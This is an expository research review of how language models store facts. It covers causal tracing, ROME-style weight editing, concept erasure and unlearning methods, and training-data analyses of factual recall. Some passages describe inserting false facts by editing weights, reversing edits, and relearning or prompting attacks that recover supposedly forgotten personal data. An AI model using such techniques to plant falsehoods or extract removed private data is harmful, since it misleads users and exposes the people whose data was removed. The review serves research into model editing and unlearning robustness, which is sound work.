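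Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels out. Among all matrices that map k\* to v\*, the edited matrix changes the stored entries least, measured by squared error. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

The formula also predicts the side effects. For any other key k, the output becomes

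Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the Space Needle, s is 1, so it receives the full change. A tower whose key gives s = 0.2 receives a fifth of it. Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps s small when two keys overlap only in directions that many keys share, but editing one subject will still affect others that share its distinctive features.

The relation is a bigger problem because it comes after the subject in the example prompt, so the key can't contain it. The model receives the same new value v\* whether the rest of the prompt is about the Space Needle's city, height or architect. ROME replaces one vector that the model uses for many facts about the subject, and relies on the search for v\* to leave the other facts intact.

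Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. Neighbours are similar subjects for which the original object is correct, so the edit shouldn't change the model's answers about them.

| Edit | New object preferred, original prompt (%) | New object preferred, paraphrases (%) | True object preferred, neighbours (%) |
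|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is clearly the best of these editors, and it also beat the others that Meng and colleagues tried. But the neighbours test checks facts about other subjects, so it misses changes to other facts about the edited subject. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which nobody had inserted. Whether this is a side effect or a reasonable consequence of the new fact depends on what the researcher meant to hold fixed.

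ROME also leaves much of the old fact in place. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Each edit adds a rank-one matrix to the original matrix, so anyone who recovered the added matrix could subtract it and get the old fact back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the added matrix's rank-one form can reveal which layer someone has edited.

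### Does the trace show where to edit?

ROME's edits generalized best to paraphrases at around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts are stored there. But they compared averages over many facts, and the layer could be a confounder. Some layers may have large tracing effects and also be easy to edit for reasons unrelated to where any particular fact is stored.

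In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) instead compared individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect and ROME's rewrite score, which is the rise in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the two measures should be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

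They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each variable explains (R²). Including the layer in the regression amounts to back-door adjustment for it.

| Edit | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false object with ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| The same edit, tested on paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Erase the true object with ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
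| Force the true answer from a noised prompt by fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The top row is less striking than it looks because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer to explain. Scores on paraphrases vary more, and there the tracing effect adds 2.4 points. The largest gain is only 3.2 points, in the last row, where the edit imitates causal tracing by starting from the same kind of noise. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

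Their explanation is that information builds up across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. An edit might also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which is the central issue in the dispute over subspace patching.

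Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing finds activations that carry information about a fact, but doesn't show where to change the model to get the desired effect. A successful edit is therefore no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, so ROME's success can't confirm the results of causal tracing.

### How the corruption shapes the trace

The trace also depends on how the researcher damages the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding Gaussian noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the perceptron outputs of GPT-2 XL in groups of neighbouring layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hardly visible when they replaced the subject.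 The highest value with noise was two to five times the highest value with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike those in training and so breaks mechanisms that would otherwise work. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives an object. An attention head that normally helps with this task appeared harmful under noise, but not when they swapped the names. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that noise always exaggerates the peak. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

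The two corruptions also measure different things. The Colosseum is a famous European landmark too, so replacing the Eiffel Tower with it keeps that information, and the restored activation only has to supply what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower. Noise removes the shared properties as well, so the measured effect includes restoring them. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, which comes closer to isolating the fact but doesn't fully do so, because the two buildings differ in much more than their city.

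### Is the fact gone or only suppressed?

Changing a model's answer is easier than removing the knowledge behind it. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) gives three requirements for unlearning a fact. First, the model should no longer give the fact's object a high probability, even when the prompt is paraphrased. Second, its predictions for other facts should stay the same. Third, someone who queries the model should not be able to tell the removed fact from one that was never in the training data. Only the third requirement distinguishes removal from suppression. Many methods begin by locating the fact, often with causal tracing, and then edit the weights they identify.

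It is hard to check whether such methods find the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got round this by planting facts in known places. They continued training two open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with 1,200 profiles of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let texts about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three removal methods:

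- AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME, edits perceptron matrices in early and middle layers and restricts the change to directions that leave a set of other facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the facts to forget and the facts to keep differ, and updates only those parts.
- SimNPO trains the model further to make the unwanted answers less likely, without locating them first.

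Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much a removal method had changed it. They then calculated the probability that a weight holding the unwanted facts scored higher than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO did best of the three methods, at 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle", a simple training method that was given the correct weights and reached 0.915. So a model can stop giving an answer even when the edit has barely singled out the weights that store it.

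To see what remained, the researchers trained the edited models briefly on data about other people, then prompted them for each forgotten address up to 200 times. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. The extra training data contained none of the forgotten addresses, so most of the recovered ones must still have been in the weights, though some could be lucky guesses because email addresses are more predictable than the other data. For numerical data, such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did, so imprecise edits aren't always easy to reverse.

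The planted facts may be unusually hard to find. Boglioni and colleagues scattered them over randomly chosen single weights, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that facts sit in the perceptrons of certain layers. They also used the layers recommended in earlier work instead of running causal tracing on their own models. However, AlphaEdit's precision was no better when they counted only the weights it could edit. They warn that facts in ordinary models may not be stored locally at all, in which case no method could score well on such a test.

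Better ways to choose the location might help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer, and hypothesizes that edits at the lookup stage are harder to undo. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact is still in the residual stream and another prompt may bring it out. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines a different problem. Further training changes the weights, so components located beforehand may not be the ones that matter afterwards. The paper's evidence suggests that gradient-based methods can identify in advance some of the components that will matter after training.

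### Deleting features from the weights

Fact-by-fact editing is a poor way to remove everything a model has learned about a subject. To erase uranium with ROME or a similar method, someone would have to list every relation in which uranium appears. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, instead delete the subject's features from the weights. Their method, PISCES, uses the fact that a perceptron's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

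perceptron output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is a vector of weights belonging to one neuron, and aᵢ is how active that neuron is. A sparse autoencoder splits each vᵢ into features. The researchers find the features that mainly promote or suppress words related to the concept, check them by hand, and select the vectors in which those features are strong. They then set those features to a negative value, rebuild the vectors, and put them back into the model.

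They erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, and asked 50 questions about each. To test relearning, they trained the edited model on text about the concept after filtering out passages that contained the answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of the unedited model's score. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads its changes over several layers. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods that train the model further.

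| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge exam | Erased concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

RMU and PISCES perform almost equally well in every column but the last. After relearning, RMU's model was nearly back to its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had only been inaccessible. PISCES did much better, but its model still recovered to 65%. Some of that recovery may be new learning, because a model can infer answers from related text that doesn't state them. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned about the concept would show how much of the recovery is new learning.

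Low recovery doesn't prove that a removal was clean either. After editing with MEMIT, Gemma-2-2B recovered to only 52%, about the same as with PISCES. But MEMIT had also reduced the model's score on the general exam to 57% of the original, so the model may have been too damaged to relearn.

PISCES may suppress a concept as well as delete it. Setting a feature to a negative value pushes the output away from the concept's words, whereas deleting the feature would have no effect on them. PISCES does not edit the attention heads, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues note may also store knowledge. It depends on the autoencoder having suitable features, and it worked poorly for uranium, which had none that were precise enough.

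PISCES also removes a whole subject rather than a link between a subject and an object. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists PISCES under concept erasure and treats knowledge editing as a separate task with a different target.

### Why related facts suffer

Every method in the table reduced accuracy more on similar topics than on the general exam. For Harry Potter, the similar topics included *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. Boglioni and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. When they made AlphaEdit more aggressive, it removed the facts it was meant to keep almost as fast as the facts it was meant to remove. Some methods did so badly when the facts to forget and the facts to keep were the same kind of personal data that the researchers always used different kinds, such as email addresses to forget and another field to keep. Their results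 may therefore understate the damage to closely related facts.

A likely cause is that models store related knowledge in overlapping ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), using six small models trained on the same Wikipedia text. For part of the training, they sent updates from biology articles only to a small set of weights reserved for biology. The longer they did this, the more clearly the models' activations for biology separated from those for other topics. They then removed biology from all six models with the same three unlearning methods.

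At the same level of forgetting, the models with the best-separated knowledge lost about four times less on other topics under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost 1.3 times less, with overlapping error bars. The models lost more on topics close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than on distant ones. The data and the unlearning methods were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap, but their result is the most direct evidence so far that shared storage causes the side effects.

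### Unlearning as adjustment for a confounder

Another approach uses a causal graph to define what the model should output once it has forgotten someone, without trying to locate the fact. It builds on *Who's Harry Potter*, an unlearning method that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published in 2023. They replaced names in a text with generic ones, such as "Harry Potter" with "Jon", recorded what the model predicted next, and trained the model to make the same predictions for the original text.

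Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, explain why this works. Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Let X be the text up to some point, "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", and let Y be what follows, "Rantzau". Let E be the facts about Wattenbach. These facts shape what an author writes both before and after that point, so E is a common cause of the two:

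X ← E → Y, and X → Y

The direct arrow from X to Y covers everything a reader could predict without knowing about Wattenbach, such as that a place name comes next. The path through E is what the model should forget. Liu and colleagues therefore define the target as the distribution that remains after back-door adjustment for E:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e P(Y | X = x, E = e) P(E = e)

The sum covers alternative worlds in which Wattenbach was born elsewhere or had another profession. The model has learned from only one world, so Liu and colleagues imitate the others by changing names. They replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with another name, such as "Paul Marston", and instruct the model to complete a passage about Marston. They then move the probability the model assigns to Marston's name back to Wattenbach's. They repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions, and train the model to match the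 average on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page.

Suppose the model originally gives "Rantzau" a probability of 60%, and gives it 2%, 1% and 0% when Wattenbach's name is replaced with three other names. The new target is the average of those three, 1%. In a sentence about Rantzau that doesn't involve Wattenbach, there is no name to replace, so the target stays close to the original prediction and the model retains what it learned about the town.

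The researchers tested this on 100 little-known people with Wikipedia pages. The table gives their results for making Llama 2 7B forget two people at a time. The score combines how far the answers are from the truth with GPT-4's rating of how little they reveal. Higher scores are better. One attack puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real question. The other adds vectors to the prompt that are optimised to make the model start its reply by agreeing to answer.

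| Method | Direct questions | Many answered questions first | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal anything | 82.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |
| *Who's Harry Potter*, rebuilt | 75.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, one name | 87.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 names | 86.4 | 86.7 | 75.8 |

Averaging over many names made little difference to these scores. Its main benefit was that the model made up less. GPT-4 judged that the version with 20 names declined to answer 84% of questions about the forgotten people, compared with 49% for the rebuilt original. The method also kept the model's other knowledge largely intact without training it on texts it was meant to remember.

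The causal graph is a useful guide to the design, but the procedure departs from the formula. E should range over facts about real people, whereas the researchers used names GPT-4 had made up, because lesser-known names worked better. The model has few facts about such names, so the average mostly reflects its predictions for someone absent from its training data. That is a sensible target for forgetting a person, but it isn't an average over alternative life histories.

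The graph also assumes that earlier text influences later text and not the reverse, and that facts about everyone and everything else stay fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that the first assumption fails for a sentence like "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", where the name at the end determines the country at the start. The second is least plausible for famous people, whom the test set excludes, because facts about them are connected to many other facts.

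A further test used invented authors to compare models treated with the method against a model retrained without the unwanted data. When the researchers removed a tenth of the authors, the two versions of the method came closest to the retrained model, and the version that used one name came closer than the version that averaged over many. Averaging spreads the probability too evenly over possible answers, whereas a model that was never trained on text about an author still makes definite guesses. Averaging over more names therefore made the model more cautious but less like the retrained one.

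All of these tests measure outputs. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, as it did after ELM and RMU. Their graph defines what a model without the knowledge should predict, but a model can match those predictions and still have the old facts in its weights.

### Does the statement from 2022 still hold?

Elazar and colleagues' statement about erasing a subject–object pair still holds by the standard they were discussing, a counterfactual model that differs from the original only in the encoding under study. None of these methods has removed one link from an ordinary model and shown both that it can't be recovered and that the other facts about the subject and object are unchanged. If erasing a pair means making a model stop giving one answer, it has become easy, and ROME could replace the answer in 2022.

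Finding the fact seems to be a large part of the difficulty. The oracle in LACUNA used a simple training method and still gave the best overall results, because it was given the weights to change. This was possible only because the researchers had chosen those weights before training the model on the data, and the oracle removed facts about a hundred people at once rather than a single fact. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training so that someone can remove it later. In existing models, researchers can't yet get a clean estimate of a fact's effect on an answer by deleting the fact. The answer may not depend on a stored fact at all if the subject and object often occur together.

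## Can training data show what causes a factual answer, without editing the model?

Researchers who can't cleanly remove one fact from a model can instead study the text it learned from. Elazar and colleagues (2022) left the model unedited and treated statistics of its training text as the cause and its answers as the outcome.

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that completes factual prompts has learned the facts or relies on shortcuts. Given "Barack Obama was born in ___", a model might name the place that appears most often alongside Obama in the training text and ignore the word "born". A correlation between the model's answers and how often subject and answer appear together doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the right answer also tends to appear often with its subject. The researchers considered it highly impractical to change these counts and retrain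 the model, so they used a causal graph and back-door adjustment instead.

### From training text to a prediction

Each test combines a fact with a pattern, which is a phrasing with two slots, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". The researchers fill in the subject, leave the object blank and record the model's prediction. The model can choose only from the objects that the dataset lists for that relation.

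In simplified form, the graph contains these chains:

- facts about the world → how often a subject and an object share a sentence → which object shares the most sentences with that subject
- relation → patterns → which object appears most often with each pattern
- facts, patterns and co-occurrence counts → sentences → training text → model
- model and prompt → prediction

Elazar and colleagues used it to test three explanations of a prediction. The model may have memorised the exact sentence. It may instead predict the object that appears most often with the pattern, whatever the subject, or the one that appears most often with the subject, whatever the pattern.

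| Hypothesis | Treated case | Matched control | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The full sentence occurs in the training text | Same subject and object, in a pattern for which the sentence doesn't occur | Pattern, truth of the fact, subject–object count |
| Pattern–object | The object is the most frequent one with this pattern | Same subject and pattern, next most frequent object | Whether the full sentence occurs |
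| Subject–object | The object is the most frequent one with this subject | Same subject and pattern, next most frequent object | Subject–object count |

The last column follows from the graph. A sentence is more likely to occur word for word if its pattern is common and its subject and object often appear together, and both of these could also help the model answer without that sentence. For the third hypothesis, the adjustment is

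P(match | do(top)) = Σ_c P(match | top, count = c) P(count = c)

"Top" means the object shares more sentences with the subject than any other object does, and "match" means the model predicts this object. Few pairs have exactly the same count, so the researchers sorted the counts into five categories: 0–1, 2–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000.

### Matched cases and anti-patterns

Apple's web browser, Safari, illustrates the matching. Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so Apple is the treated object and Google is its control. Both counts fall into the same category. When a model completes "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple", the Apple case scores 1 and the Google case scores 0.

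This result can't distinguish a shortcut from knowledge, because Apple is also the right answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations. An anti-pattern takes the same type of object but expresses a different relation, so the usual answer is probably wrong. The type has to stay the same because models are good at filling a gap with the right kind of word. A prompt about Safari's birthplace would produce a place name, which would hide a shortcut towards Apple. With the anti-pattern "Safari was sold to ___", the model in their example answers "Boeing", so neither case scores. With "Paris is not the capital of ___", it answers "France", which counts as evidence that the pattern didn't affect its answer.

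The Obama example shows what the estimate is supposed to mean. In the real training text, Chicago appears with Barack Obama more often than any other place. Elazar and colleagues imagine a second training text in which Washington appears with him most often, and a model trained on it that answers "Washington". Neither answer depends on Obama's actual birthplace, Honolulu.

The calculation uses no results from that second model. If the real model answers "Chicago", the Chicago case scores 1 and the Washington case scores 0, although the prompt, the model and the prediction are the same in both. The Washington case is used to estimate what would happen to Chicago if it no longer came first. This works only if the two cities, when their counts are in the same category, have no other differences that affect the answer.

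### The effects in 32 models

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and related models, all trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of BERT trained with different random starting weights and data order. ALBERT is a smaller variant that reuses weights across layers. The table gives the average treatment effects in percentage points.

| Model | Subject–object | Pattern–object | Exact match |
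|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 | 2.95 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 | 4.14 |
| MultiBERTs (mean of 25) | 17.83 | 9.12 | 3.73 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 | 5.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 | 6.32 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 | 4.24 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 | 4.89 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.83 | 16.62 | 5.39 |

The subject–object effect is the largest in every model except RoBERTa, where the pattern–object effect is almost three times as large. The researchers trained this RoBERTa on BERT's data, so the training text probably doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the training task may explain it, because BERT and ALBERT also learn to judge whether sentences belong together and RoBERTa doesn't. Whatever the cause, the same statistic can affect models very differently depending on how they learn from the text.

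The effects behind these averages also vary widely by relation. In the MultiBERTs, the subject–object effect is 57.64 points for "capital of" and 57.73 for "manufacturer", but 1.93 for "place of birth" and 0.01 for "occupation". The proposed mechanism therefore has almost no measured effect for the relation that includes Obama's birthplace.

Two controls help to interpret the figures. The first uses models with random weights, which have learned nothing from any text. Their subject–object effects lie between −0.12 and 0.48, so the calculation alone doesn't explain the effects in trained models. Their pattern–object effects vary more, from −3.52 to 3.58, and ALBERT-base's effect of 3.10 is hard to interpret because it falls within that range. The second control is a perfect predictor, which always gives the right answer. Its effects are 1.62 for exact match, 0 for pattern–object and 0.23 for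 subject–object.

### What does an effect of 18.54 mean?

For BERT-base, Elazar and colleagues write that 18.54% of predictions "will be based on the most co-occurring object". The calculation gives something else, a difference between two match rates:

effect = (rate of predicting the most frequent object) − (rate of predicting the next most frequent object)

Each rate is an average over the count categories. A difference of 18.54 points could come from rates of 18.54% and 0%, or from 50% and 31.46%, in which case the model names the most frequent object half the time. Even the first rate in each pair wouldn't be the share of predictions based on co-occurrence, because a model can name the most frequent object for other reasons.

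One such reason is that the model has learned the fact. Suppose a model answers only from learned facts and gets all of 100 ordinary prompts right. The right object is the one that co-occurs most often with the subject in 60 of them, and second most often in 10. If all the counts fall into one category, the effect is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Adding 100 anti-patterns on which the model names neither of these two objects lowers the effect to 25. That is more than BERT-base's 18.54, even though this model doesn't use co-occurrence at all. The adjustment doesn't prevent this, because the third formula holds the count category fixed but not whether the object is the right answer.

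The perfect predictor should expose this problem, and its effect of 0.23 suggests that the problem is negligible, but the figure is puzzling. For the effect to be close to zero on ordinary prompts, the correct object would have to be the second most frequent companion about as often as it is the most frequent, which is hard to believe for capitals and their countries. Elazar and colleagues attribute the low figure to their experimental design but don't show how the design produces it. Their worked examples don't explain it either, because a correct answer to an ordinary prompt counts as a match for Safari but not for Paris. Reporting the effect separately for ordinary prompts and anti-patterns would help.

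Answers to anti-patterns can be hard to interpret. Many anti-patterns contain a negation, such as "is not located in" or "never listens to". A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France" may have used the words "capital of" and missed the "not". It would then have misunderstood the sentence, but without ignoring the relation. Other anti-patterns share a plausible answer with the original. The field someone works in is a sensible guess for "invented the field of", even for a careful reader.

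### Testing the assumptions

The estimates rely on the assumption that the researchers measured every confounder, which Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. They leave a sensitivity analysis to future work. It would calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.

A subject's name is a likely confounder. The prompts come from ParaRel, which includes "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari". Texts about the car often mention its maker, and a model can also get the answer from the name alone, however often the two appear together. This could account for some of the very large effect for manufacturers. Names can also matter when they don't contain the answer. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian. They argue that a model doesn't need such guesses for facts that were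 in its training text, but it may not have retained those facts.

The researchers drew the graph by hand, revising it until they agreed. The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones, because each is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. The data can't confirm most of these assumptions. Adding an arrow from the subject's name to the prediction would require adjusting for the name as well, which would be hard because each name has only a few objects to compare.

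Comparable cases are already scarce, because whether an object comes first depends on the same counts that the researchers adjust for. If a subject shares 500 sentences with one object and five with the next, the two fall into different categories, and the comparison has to come from other subjects. Narrow categories make this more common and can violate positivity, but wide ones leave confounding in place. For example, the top category has no upper limit, so Paris and France, which share 31,535 sentences, count as comparable to Paris and Germany, which share 3,042.

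The exact-match estimate has a related problem. A given sentence either occurs in the training text or doesn't, so nobody can compare the same subject, object and pattern with and without that occurrence. The matched control uses another pattern, which may simply be a less clear prompt than the one that occurs in ordinary text.

These analyses also require access to the training text. Elazar and colleagues couldn't analyse the released RoBERTa because its original data weren't public, so they trained their own.

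### When the observed trend points the wrong way

Hidden confounding can do more than exaggerate an effect. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied how many times a symbol must occur in training text before a model learns to predict it well. They generated the text with probabilistic automata, which move between states at random, with fixed probabilities, and write a symbol at each move. This setup let them both observe how often a symbol occurred and set that frequency themselves.

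In the observational version, they drew many automata at random, generated a text from each, trained a model on it, and compared the symbol's count with the model's error. In the causal version, they generated texts from each automaton with a chosen number of occurrences of the symbol. At each count, the observational average gives more weight to the automata that more often produce that count, much as the simple comparison of political articles gave more weight to one politician. The causal average weights the automata the same way at every count.

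With 50-state automata, the causal error fell as the symbol's count rose, but the observed error increased until about 250 occurrences and then declined. Someone with only the observational data would have concluded that, up to that point, more examples make a symbol harder to learn. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues explain that the automata that rarely generate the symbol are also easier to learn.

Facts could be confounded in the same way, since rarely mentioned facts differ from frequently mentioned ones in other ways too. But the automata are far simpler than natural language, so the experiment can't show how large the error is for facts about people and places.

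### Retraining on altered text

By 2025, the experiment that Elazar and colleagues had ruled out was possible on a small scale. The OLMo models come with their training text, saved checkpoints and the settings needed to resume training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, changed the training text that followed it, and retrained the model on the changed text.

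To suppress a fact, researchers replaced every document that mentioned both its subject and its object with an unrelated document, usually of exactly the same length. This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch of training data. Accuracy fell on the targeted facts and barely changed on all others. But accuracy on the targeted facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always names the most common object for the relation. Moving documents that mentioned both subject and object into an earlier stretch also made the model learn more of the facts early, though not all of them.

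A broader version replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object (17.3% to 43.7% of the documents) and suppressed learning completely. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning the entities cause the learning, and that documents containing both names are only part of the explanation. The rest may come from earlier text or from chains of documents that link the two names. The broader edit also removes the object's name from that stretch of training data, which could make the model less likely to give that name as any answer. The stable accuracy on other facts is evidence against widespread damage, but many of those facts have different objects and so don't test for this effect.

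These results support the 2022 study's claim that co-occurrence has a causal effect, but they don't confirm its estimates. The 2022 study estimated the effect of being a subject's most frequent object, in finished models that fill in gaps. The retraining experiment tested the effect of removing all shared documents from a short stretch early in training, in models that predict the next word.

Retraining also doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut. A document with both names may state the fact, so removing it would also hurt a model that learns facts properly. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge samples of the documents that their search methods had matched to questions. Between 9.8% and 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and dataset. A sharper test would replace only the sentences that state the fact with sentences that contain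 the same two names but express a different relation. If the model still learned the answer, it would have to be using co-occurrence or some other cue.

### Blocking the other routes to an answer

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, combined a causal graph with retraining. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on Persian text, then tested it on 500 facts in Persian. In their graph, the model can reach a right answer by transferring the fact from English, learning it from the Persian text, or guessing it from cues such as a Persian-sounding name.

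They removed sentences from the Persian text to block the second route. To weaken the third, they offered "hard" wrong answers that fit the same cues, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, and compared these with wrong answers drawn at random from the same relation. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Change to the Persian text | Text removed (%) | Accuracy, hard options (%) | Accuracy, random options (%) |
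|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| None | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 0.61 | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.50 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.09 | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Random other sentences removed | 7.79 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

The last row is a good control. Removing a similar amount of text without touching the facts did no harm, so the losses in the other rows come from what the researchers removed, not how much. Removing the sentences that name both the subject and the object caused a loss of 6.6 points, compared with 14.2 points for removing every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues think that the model also learns from subjects and objects in neighbouring sentences. If so, the counts by Elazar and colleagues would miss part of the relevant exposure,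 because they only cover co-occurrences within sentences.

Another possible explanation is that a name must appear in the Persian training data before the model can use facts it learned from English. The neutral sentences tested this by keeping the name but leaving out the facts, and accuracy fell further. But these sentences were repetitive, and the repetition itself may have lowered accuracy.

The two sets of options show how much a shallow cue can distort the result. After removing every Persian mention of the subject, Oji and colleagues looked at the facts the model got right in English. With random options, it also answered 55.2% of the facts about Persian subjects correctly in Persian, compared with 48.7% of those about globally known subjects. With hard options, the order reversed, to 25.0% and 41.5%. The 2022 study used all the objects listed for a relation as candidates, which resembles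 the random set, so the same cue from names was available there.

### The cost of a true counterfactual

Both retraining studies changed many documents at once. Measuring the effect of a single example takes much more computation. According to *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), it requires two training runs that are identical except for one row of one batch. The study injected a 194-token passage and tracked the difference between paired runs to the end of training. By then the effect had decayed, so the timing of the measurement mattered as much as what was measured. Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on the same data in the same order, which they attributed to noise from spreading the training over several processors. They averaged over three or five runs for each condition.

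*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many experiments within one training run. This works if the experiments are independent, meaning that the distribution of each experiment's outcomes doesn't depend on which others are present. Researchers can then estimate every effect by comparing a run that contains all the changes with one that contains none. Independence is hard to achieve for facts, because changing how often Paris appears with France could also affect an experiment on Lyon. The paper suggests checking for such dependencies in shorter runs that continue training an existing model.

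### Frequency and linear encodings of facts

Training text may also determine which facts researchers can edit with linear methods. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied a simple approximation of how a model gets from a subject to an object:

object activation ≈ W × (subject activation) + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for all subjects of a relation, such as all countries when the question is their capital. The researchers scored each relation by how often an edit based on this map changed the model's answer to a different object.

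For OLMo models, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose checkpoints could be followed, the threshold held regardless of the stage of training.

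A model can know facts without encoding them linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear edit worked for only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. An experiment that uses linear edits on such facts could find a weak effect even though the model knows them.

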